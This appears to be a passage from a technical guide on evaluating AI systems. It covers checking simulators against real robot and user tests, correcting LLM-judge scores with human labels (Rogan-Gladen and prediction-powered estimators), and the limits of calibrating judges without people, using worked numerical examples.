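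Suppose the company with 10,000 monthly deliverables lets its AI system ask clients about the brief before starting work. The company tests three versions of the system, including the current one, version B, on two client simulators.

| Version | Acceptable work with real clients | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| C | 64% | 72% | 60% |
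| Average | 54.7% | 67.3% | 54.7% |

Simulator X ranks the versions correctly but overstates every success rate. If the company used X for planning, it would expect 7,000 acceptable deliverables a month from version B and get 6,000. X also halves the differences between versions, so an improvement looks less valuable than it is. Simulator Y gets the average exactly right but ranks B above C. If the company relied on Y, it would keep version B and get 400 fewer acceptable deliverables a month than it would with C.

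Pearson correlation, the usual measure of agreement, does not reliably detect either problem. It measures how closely the points fit a straight line, regardless of the line's height or slope. X has a perfect correlation of 1, and Y has 0.95 even though it picks the wrong version.

For this reason *SimFoundry* (2026), a study of simulated robot tests, also reports mean maximum rank violation. For each system, this measure takes the largest real performance difference between that system and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all systems. X scores 0. For Y, the differences are 0, 4 and 4 points, which average 2.7. The measure penalises misordering very different systems more than misordering similar ones, but it does not reflect the level of the success rates.

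In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates for robots were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in all but one case, but the comparison between the robots' control programs was still valid. In *WorldComposer* (2026), the simulated rates were close to the real ones, and the correlation between them was 0.91.

### Simulated robots compared with real ones

Testing a real robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Researchers use two main kinds of simulator instead. A physics simulator calculates how objects move and collide. A world model is a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement.

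In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned two- to five-minute videos of real places into scenes for a physics simulator. They ran the same controllers (programs that convert camera images and instructions into movements) in the real and simulated scenes, and the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.9. They also found that the openly available world models of the time modelled contact between objects too unreliably to estimate performance well.

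World models have since improved. *RoboWorld* (July 2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 between results for eight controllers in its world model and their results in RoboArena, a large set of real-robot tests. Repeating the tests in the world model took the equivalent of 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

A simulator with a correlation this high can still be inaccurate on some tasks. The physics simulator in *X2Real* (2026) had a correlation of 0.96 on general handling tasks, but only 0.74 after the researchers included three tasks that need precision. In one of these, putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the robot succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation.

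Average success rates can also look accurate when the individual predictions are poor. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models on 105 real attempts by seven controllers. The published rates imply that only nine of these attempts succeeded. The last row of the table shows how a model that always predicted failure would score.

| | Real successes reproduced (of 9) | Real failures shown as successes (of 96) | Average error in a controller's success rate |
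|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's model, SkeLAM | 3 | 7 | 4.8 points |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0 | 3 | 7.6 points |
| Always predicting failure | 0 | 0 | 8.6 points |

SkeLAM showed 10 successes, close to the real total of nine, but only three of those 10 attempts had really succeeded. Cosmos-Predict2.5 reproduced none of the real successes and did barely better than predicting failure every time.

World models can also show a task succeeding when it should have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grip the object. The effect was largest for weak controllers, making them look better than they were. Extra training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but the paper measured this against a physics simulator rather than real robots.

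### How many real trials a simulator can save

Many simulated trials can make a small number of real ones more informative. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran 60 real tests of a robot picking up objects and simulated the same tests. They used the average difference between the real and simulated results to correct the results from hundreds of further simulations. How many real tests this saved depended on how well the paired results agreed.

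| Controller | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the tests included one difficult starting position. The simulator's results showed that this position was harder than the others, but not which of the easier tests would go badly. A correlation that comes mainly from mixing easy and hard cases may disappear when the cases are similar.

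Running more simulations doesn't remove the need for real trials. With four starting positions, Badithela and colleagues gained little from running more than about 500 extra simulations, because the 60 pairs gave only a rough estimate of the simulator's error. The correction also assumes that the extra simulated objects are representative of the real ones, and in this study they came from a different collection. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to data without exact pairs, such as real trials of an older version of the system.

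A better scoring method can save more real trials than a simulator does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, describes a method that cut real trials by about 45% by scoring how far the robot got, not only whether it succeeded. In one comparison, 18 trials scored this way were enough to establish a difference that would otherwise have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

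### How to validate a simulator

To validate a simulator, a company runs the same systems with it and with real users or equipment, then compares the results. How closely the results must match depends on what the company will use the simulator for.

1. Decide whether the simulator has to rank systems, estimate a success rate or find failures.
2. Choose several systems, including some that perform similarly and at least one unlike those used to build the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar robot controllers may misrank one that behaves in new ways. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its own rankings with reality on only one task and three controllers, which is too few to show much.
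3. Give every system the same tasks, starting conditions and final check in both settings. Run each task more than once, because both people and simulators vary.
4. Compare the rankings and the success rates separately. Report the average gap in percentage points as well as the correlation.
5. Compare the outcomes of individual tasks. Count how many real failures the simulator reproduced and how many it showed as successes.
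6. Read or watch a sample of attempts and compare the kinds of failure. *PlayWorld* (2026) does this by comparing how often each type of failure occurs in its world model and on real robots. Look at successes as well, since in one *X2Real* task the robot succeeded in both settings but did so in different ways.
7. Repeat the comparison for each important user group and level of difficulty. Use separate runs to sort the tasks by difficulty, so that luck in the sorting doesn't look like an error in the simulator.

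The real tests need enough trials to rank systems reliably, because otherwise a disagreement with the simulator could come from an error in the real tests. If two systems succeed 50% and 60% of the time, and each gets 50 real trials, the worse one will come out ahead about 13% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do only a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area of the service. If the company uses human conversations to improve the simulator, it should use different conversations to validate it. It also needs new comparisons when the system or its users change.

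## Calibrating an automated check against human labels

Calibrating a verifier means using human labels to measure its errors and correct its score. The same procedure works for a judge model, a test suite or any other verifier that returns pass or fail.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Define what the score should measure, such as the share of this month's 10,000 deliverables that a specialist would accept under the rubric.
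2. Draw outputs at random from that whole group, whatever the judge decided about them.
3. Ask two qualified people to label each output separately, using the judge's rubric. Neither should see the other's labels or the judge's verdicts.
4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen before the labelling starts.
5. Compare the final labels with the judge's verdicts, and calculate sensitivity, specificity and J, each with a margin of error.

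A sample of 100 outputs that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected is usable only if the company weights the two halves by how often the judge accepts and rejects. In the running example, about 82 of the accepted outputs and 18 of the rejected ones would be good. Without the weights, the company would calculate a sensitivity and a specificity of about 82% each, when the true figures are 90% and 70%.

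Having a second expert label every output doubles the labelling work, so some teams have the second expert label only part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, the judge agreed with the expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.52 and 0.54). On the responses where both experts agreed, the judge gave the same answer 44.9% of the time, rising to 85.2% after the researchers merged the four answers into two. Distinctions that nobody needs are therefore worth dropping before calibration.

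The rule for settling disagreements between human raters can change the result. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which checks a judge that looks for errors, counts an error only if both raters flagged it independently. If two experts disagreed on 20 of the company's 200 outputs, this rule would count all 20 as acceptable. Rejecting an output if either expert flagged it would lower the measured success rate by ten percentage points.

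Labelling has to be blind because people tend to adopt a verdict they have already seen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled passages from community conversations by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a model and often adopted them. Grading the model against these labels significantly raised its measured performance. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save them time. Specialists with a precise rubric may be harder to influence than crowdworkers on a subjective task, but hiding the verdicts takes almost no effort.

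### Measuring the judge's error rates

Suppose the company draws 200 deliverables and the results match the true rates exactly.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts reject | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 108 out of 120, or 90%, with a 95% margin of error of ±5.4 percentage points. Specificity is 56 out of 80, or 70%, and its margin is wider, at ±10 points, because specificity is measured on fewer outputs and is closer to 50%. J is 0.60, but even with 200 labels, the company knows only that it is probably between 0.49 and 0.71.

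The usual formula for these margins fails when a judge makes no mistakes in a small sample. If the judge accepted all 20 good outputs, the formula would give a sensitivity of 100% with a margin of zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the standard remedy of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before calculating. The estimate becomes 21 out of 22, or about 95%, with a margin of ±9 points.

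### Why the raw score is wrong

Let θ be the true share of acceptable outputs, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the good outputs and a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so the share it accepts overall is

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

For the company, p = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the raw score is 66%. Grading more outputs with the same judge only brings the score closer to this wrong figure.

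The formula also shows that the direction of the error depends on the quality of the work. This judge's raw score is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when θ is above it, and the two kinds of error cancel at exactly 75%. The formula can be rearranged as p = J·θ + (1 − q₀), so a ten-point increase in the true success rate raises this judge's score by only six points.

Solving for θ gives the correction:

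θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The company's figures give (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models. If the denominator, J, is close to zero, the judge accepts good and bad work at nearly the same rate, and small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the result.

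### The prediction-powered estimator

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not use the experts' overall acceptance rate, 120 of 200 randomly chosen deliverables, which is already an estimate of the true success rate.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the difference between the judge's and the experts' scores on the labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's score on the rest. In the example, the judge accepts 66% of the labelled outputs and the experts accept 60%, so the company subtracts six points from the judge's score of 66% on the other 9,800 outputs and gets an estimate of 60%.

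A weighted version, often called PPI++, starts from the experts' figure and uses the judge to adjust it:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂ₗ)

Here ȳ is the share of labelled outputs the experts accepted, p̂ₗ is the share of the same outputs the judge accepted, and p̂ is the share of unlabelled outputs the judge accepted. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With λ = 0 the company uses the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it gets the unweighted estimator. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts', and for this judge it is about 0.63.

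The adjustment is useful when the random sample is unusually good or bad. Suppose the experts accept 63% of the labelled outputs. The judge accepts 68% of the same outputs but only 66% of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample was probably a little better than the rest. The weighted estimate is 63% + 0.63 × (66% − 68%), or about 61.7%, which is closer to the true 60%.

### How precise 200 labels are

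All three approaches give the right answer on average, at least with large samples, but they differ in precision. Let m be the number of labelled outputs (200, of which m₁ = 120 are good and m₀ = 80 are bad), and n the number of unlabelled ones (9,800). The large-sample variances are:

- Human labels alone: θ(1 − θ) / m
- Rogan-Gladen: [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²
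- Best-weighted prediction-powered: [θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n)]

In the last formula, ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. For two yes-or-no variables, ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.385 for this judge. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The table gives each margin in percentage points, followed by the number of human labels that would give the same margin without a judge.

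| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity | Judge with 95% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 (200 labels) | ±6.8 (200 labels) |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.7 (about 120) | ±3.5 (about 740) |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | ±5.9 (about 265) | ±3.2 (about 875) |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±5.4 (about 320) | ±3.1 (about 940) |

The company would do better to ignore the weaker judge than to correct its results with Rogan-Gladen. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring the judge's error rates with only 200 labels, and dividing by J² makes the variance 2.8 times as large. Grading a million more outputs would reduce the margin only from 8.7 to 8.6 points. With the better judge, the measured error rates vary less from sample to sample and J is 0.9, so dividing by J² does little harm.

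Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J of at least about 0.71, even in the most favourable case. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

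*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a random sample of labels and a large amount of data, even the unweighted prediction-powered estimator is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator, unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator can be more precise than the best-weighted version of the prediction-powered estimator.

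They then tried the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and the estimators were given a random 10% of them, fewer than 50. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were nearly useless, at 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average. Those from the weighted estimator were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The intervals based on the raw judge scores were narrow, but in some comparisons they never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

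### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weighting, the estimator makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, however many outputs the judge grades. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when the labels are chosen at random and the verdicts are yes or no. The limit is about 1.6 for the company's judge and 5.1 for the better one.

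Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a new model gets 90 of 100 tasks right and the judge makes ten mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all ten failures and wrongly rejects ten successes. Half of its 20 rejections are then wrong, so the number of rejections is only a rough guide to the number of failures. Although the judge is right 90% of the time, each human label combined with its verdicts is worth at most 1.8 labels used alone.

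The theorem compares how often the judge is right with how often the model is right, so it matters most when grading is about as hard as doing the task. This is often the case with a new model that is better than any available judge. The theorem doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. In a more general version by Dorner and colleagues, the limit rises from a factor of two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

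These are upper limits, and real savings can be far smaller. The company's judge is wrong 18% of the time and the AI system 40% of the time, so the general limit is about 4.4, but the actual factor is only 1.6. In the paper's experiments with chat questions and the multiple-choice test MMLU, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

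Having Llama 3.1 405B give a probability instead of a plain verdict further reduced the number of human labels needed, but the total reduction stayed below a factor of two for evaluated models about as good as the judge or better. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each one also rarely reduced the number by more than a factor of two.

### High agreement and wrong rankings

The factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²) depends on correlation, and a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose 90% of a system's outputs are good, and a judge accepts 90% of them at random. It will agree with the experts 82% of the time, the same as the company's judge, and its raw score will be correct on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good, so using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

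A judge with high agreement can also rank systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, 84% of which were right, as the answer key for grading Claude Sonnet. They made hypothetical better versions of Claude by replacing some of its wrong answers with right ones. The better the version, the lower it scored, because a model lost a point when it corrected one of GPT-4's mistakes. In a more realistic test, an answer key made from Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models.

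A judge that agrees with human labels at rate *r* can overstate or understate a system's success rate by as much as 1 − *r*. It could overstate one system's rate by that much and understate another's by the same amount, so 82% agreement guarantees the right order only if the true success rates differ by more than 36 points. Guaranteeing the order for a two-point difference would require agreement above 99%. Judges often make similar errors on similar systems, so real rankings are usually better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to confirm that.

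### Choosing which outputs to label

Random sampling is the safest choice, but some methods can give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues start the calibration set with about ten good and ten bad outputs, estimate the judge's error rates, and then add more outputs from the group that would reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulations, this gave narrower confidence intervals than using equal numbers of good and bad outputs.

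Under their rule, the company would label 106 good outputs and 94 bad ones. This would reduce the Rogan-Gladen margin only from 8.7 to 8.6 points, because the random sample's split of 120 and 80 was already close to the best one. The chosen split is also hard to achieve, because nobody knows which outputs are good until an expert has labelled them. If the company does choose the split, the share of good outputs in the sample no longer estimates the success rate, so the company can't use the prediction-powered estimator.

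*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to choose which outputs experts label. The method first measures how well the judge's scores agree with those of several other models on all the outputs. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to that on the full set. Experts label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the average error in the estimated agreement between judge and experts was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

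The resulting estimate can be biased, and the method assumes that a subset that represents how well models agree with each other also represents how well the judge agrees with people. The method is designed to estimate correlations, not success rates. It could help the company decide cheaply whether a judge is worth using, but a random sample is better for correcting the judge's score.

### Labels from an earlier batch

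Companies often want to reuse old labels. This can work if the share of good outputs has changed but the judge's error rates haven't. Suppose the company improves its AI system and the true success rate rises from 60% to 80%. If the judge still accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, its raw score is now 78%. The table shows what each method gives with the old labels.

| Method | Estimate (true rate 80%) |
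|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | 60% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 68% |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 72% |
| Raw judge score | 78% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% |

The unweighted prediction-powered method subtracts six points because that was the judge's average error in the old batch. But the average error depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. With more good work, there are fewer false acceptances and more false rejections, so the raw score is now too low instead of too high. Rogan-Gladen uses the two error rates separately, so it can correct for the new mix. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five estimators that remained unbiased when the mix changed.

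The judge's error rates might change if, for example, the new outputs are longer or have a different style. Suppose the improved system's remaining mistakes are harder to spot and the judge accepts 45% of them. The raw score is then 81%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 85%.

### One set of labels for two systems

This weakness is more serious when a company uses labels from one system to compare it with another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the test has an answer key, the true scores were known.

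In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma led by 4.8 points. The table shows estimates of this lead with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
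| Weighted prediction-powered, labels from both | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's labels made the error much larger, and the interval did not indicate a problem. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction counted the many false rejections of Gemma's answers as real failures. It then divided the difference between the raw scores by Qwen's J of 0.38, making that difference 2.6 times as large.

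With labels from both models, the prediction-powered estimator ranked the better model first but overstated its lead, and its intervals did not contain the true value. When a judge is this poor, the estimator relies mostly on the human labels, and Gemma probably happened to do better on the random third of the questions used for calibration than on the rest.

A much smaller difference in error rates can reverse a close comparison. Suppose a new version of the company's AI system produces acceptable work 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the current one. The new version uses plainer formatting, and the judge accepts only 85% of its good work, compared with 90% of the current version's. The judge accepts 30% of the bad work from both. The new version's raw score is 65.2%, slightly below the current version's 66%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the current version's error rates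 lowers the new version's score to 58.7%, compared with 60% for the current version, so the better version appears worse.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can reveal a serious mismatch, as it did in biology, but it can miss smaller ones that still matter. In maths, the two models performed almost equally well, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero. With 200 labels for each version, the company's estimate of the difference in J would have a margin of about ±0.16, so it could easily miss a change of 0.05.

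If the company has enough labels to show that both versions can safely share a correction, it may as well use them to correct each version separately. Even with separate corrections, 200 labels per version give a margin of nearly ±8 points for the difference between the versions, which is too wide to confirm a four-point improvement. The company can reduce the margin by giving both versions the same briefs and comparing the results brief by brief, since some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the brief.

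### Choosing a correction

Chen and colleagues favour the prediction-powered estimator, and Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen. Their results don't conflict, because the two groups make different assumptions about what the labelled and unlabelled outputs have in common. Fiedler shows that if the prediction-powered estimator uses labels from another system, only a weight of 1/J removes the bias, and the formula then becomes Rogan-Gladen.

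| Source of the labels | What must be the same in both groups | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the outputs being scored | Nothing more, because the sample represents them | Weighted prediction-powered |
| An earlier batch or another system | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen |
| A batch or system on which the judge's error rates differ | – | New labels |

To estimate a monthly success rate, the company should therefore label a random sample of that month's work and use the weighted estimator. Until the new labels are available, Rogan-Gladen can give a provisional estimate if J is high and there is good reason to think the error rates haven't changed.

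### When experts disagree

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose one reviewer labels each output and is wrong 10% of the time on both good and bad work. The reviewer would accept 58% of the deliverables, so both corrections would give about 58% instead of the true 60%, however many labels the company collected.

The remedy depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them overlooked something, a discussion or a third expert can settle the case. If they read a criterion differently, someone should rewrite that criterion. If they want different things from the work, a third expert won't help, and the company has to decide whose opinion the score should represent. For example, it could define success as acceptance by most specialists in the client's field, and report how many outputs the specialists disagreed on.

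Another option is to let experts give more than one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where several ratings can be correct. They found that how researchers collect and combine ratings affects which judge seems best and what people conclude about the system under test. If an expert could defend either "pass" or "fail", recording both is more accurate than forcing the expert to choose one and counting the judge wrong for choosing the other.

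The choice of human raters can affect a judge's measured agreement with humans more than the choice of judge does. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed much better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers.

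Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the rest of the group's, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But unlike the experts' ratings, theirs didn't distinguish between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. So high agreement within a panel doesn't show that its labels measure what the company cares about. A simple check is whether the labels separate work known to differ in quality. The study doesn't show why the groups differed, and the experts had an advantage in consistency because they saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones.

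Teams often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, but this comparison is usually unfair, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers compare the judge with the panel's median rating, which smooths out individual mistakes, but compare each person with other individuals. A fairer test compares each person with the median of the remaining panel members. By this measure, the best judges from the original studies did worse than people on three software tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

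He and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for outputs on which the experts agree and those on which they don't. For one task, rating descriptions of code changes, nearly half the items were seriously disputed, which the overall agreement figure had hidden. But a judge may seem to beat people on disputed items because the researchers chose items whose human ratings were far apart, which guarantees low agreement among those people. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on a code-summary task, that person also seemed to beat the others.

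### Reporting a judged score

Fiedler's checklist for reports includes the correction method, the source and number of the labels, the judge's error rates, and what the margins of error cover. The findings on disagreement add the identity of the panel and its rule for settling disputes. For the company, a report could be as short as this:

```text
Acceptable deliverables this month: 60% (95% interval: 55% to 65%).
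Raw judge score: 66%.

Method: weighted prediction-powered estimate. The interval covers
sampling error in the labelled and unlabelled outputs, but not
mistakes in the human labels.
Labels: 200 deliverables, drawn at random from this month's 10,000.
Panel: two specialists in the client's field, who worked separately
and did not see the judge's verdicts. They disagreed on 22
deliverables, and a third specialist decided those.
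Judge: sensitivity 90% (±5), specificity 70% (±10), J 0.60 (±0.11).
Model version, prompt and rubric: [names and dates].
```

A comparison of two systems should give the error rates for each, the difference in J with its margin, and whether the systems worked on the same briefs. If J is low or differs between the systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against trying several corrections and reporting whichever gives the most favourable result.

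## Whether automated checks can calibrate one another

Every correction so far has relied on human labels. To do without people, a company would have to measure its judge model's errors using only other automated checks. There are serious arguments that this can work, and one AI developer has done part of it.

### The case for removing people

People are a flawed reference, because experts disagree and graders change their criteria as they work. Software doesn't get tired, but its consistency varies by model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sent the same grading questions twice, minutes apart, to Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities without writing text. Its two verdicts matched on every question. Ordinary judge models vary more, and two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna matched on 71 of 82 questions.

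Automated checks can also expose one another's errors. If two judges disagree about whether a report meets a requirement, one of them is wrong, and nobody has to label the report to find that out. A program can plant a fault in a piece of work and test which judges miss it.

Checking a criticism is usually easier than finding a fault. A reviewer looking for the error in a long proof has to check every step, but one who is told that step 14 divides by zero only has to check that step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this difference. It also notes that human labelling takes longer as problems get harder and mistakes get subtler, so human labels become a less practical reference as AI systems improve.

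### What verdicts reveal without labels

Suppose the company with 10,000 monthly deliverables has no human labels. Its judge accepts 66% of the deliverables. That rate depends on the true success rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, all unknown, and many combinations of the three would produce 66%.

| True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% |
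| 66% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 50% | 90% | 58% | 66% |

Two judges produce four patterns of verdicts (both accept, only the first accepts, only the second accepts, or neither accepts). The shares of verdicts in each pattern add up to 100%, so only three of the four shares are free to vary. Three judges produce eight patterns, with seven shares free to vary. Each judge also adds two unknown error rates.

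| Set-up | Numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3 |
| Two judges | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, two groups of outputs | 6 | 6 |

With three judges, the company can solve for all the unknowns if the judges do better than chance and their errors are independent given the truth. Independence here means that, among the good deliverables and among the bad ones, knowing that one judge made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another did.

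If so, any agreement beyond chance comes from the judges responding to the same truth. Let θ be the true success rate and J₁ and J₂ the Youden's indices of two judges. The share of outputs that both accept exceeds the product of their acceptance rates by

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)·J₁·J₂

If all three judges have the company's usual error rates, any two of them will both accept a deliverable 52.2% of the time, compared with 43.6% (0.66 × 0.66) if their verdicts were unrelated. The excess is 0.0864.

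The pairs alone don't settle θ, so the calculation also needs a measure of how all three verdicts vary together. Count each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, subtract the judge's acceptance rate, multiply the three results for each output, and take the average, t. Then

t² / (c₁₂·c₁₃·c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

In the example, t is −0.0104 and the ratio is 1/6, so θ is either 60% or 40%. In the 40% solution, all three judges accept bad work more often than good work, so the assumption that they beat chance rules it out. The company has recovered the true rate and each judge's error rates without any labels.

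Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for this in 1979. Their algorithm can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth and estimating each judge's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be good, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *AGORA* (2026), which compares this method with a newer one for judge models, notes that a judge with K possible grades has K(K − 1) error rates to estimate, so a five-point scale has 20 per judge.

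In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: the populations must have different rates of disease, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests' errors must be independent given the animal's true condition. The company could use two versions of its AI system as the two populations, but the judges' error rates might then differ between them, as they did for Gemma and Qwen. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another.

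### Three judges with the same blind spot

Now suppose the three judges share a weakness. Of the 4,000 bad deliverables, 1,000 rest on a plausible but false assumption about the client's business. None of the judges can detect it, so each accepts 90% of these deliverables, the same rate as for good ones. Each judge accepts only 10% of the other 3,000. Overall, each judge still accepts 90% of the good work and 30% of the bad.

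| | Unrelated errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverables all three judges accept | 4,482 | 5,106 |
| Deliverables two judges accept | 2,214 | 1,782 |
| Deliverables one judge accepts | 1,926 | 918 |
| Deliverables no judge accepts | 1,378 | 2,194 |
| Success rate from the three-judge method | 60% | 70% |
| Specificity from the three-judge method | 70% | 90% |
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |
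| True specificity | 70% | 70% |

With the blind spot, the three-judge method estimates a success rate of 70%, which is further from the true rate than the raw score of 66%. It also makes the judges look much more accurate than they are. The method has sorted the deliverables into 7,000 that the judges treat as good and 3,000 they treat as bad, and it cannot detect that 1,000 are in the wrong group.

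The verdicts would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong answer fits all eight patterns perfectly. It would still fit perfectly with ten judges if they all had the same blind spot. The judges' agreement would not reveal the mistake either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement within a panel is zero both when the judges are unanimously right and when they are unanimously wrong.

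### How often models make the same mistake

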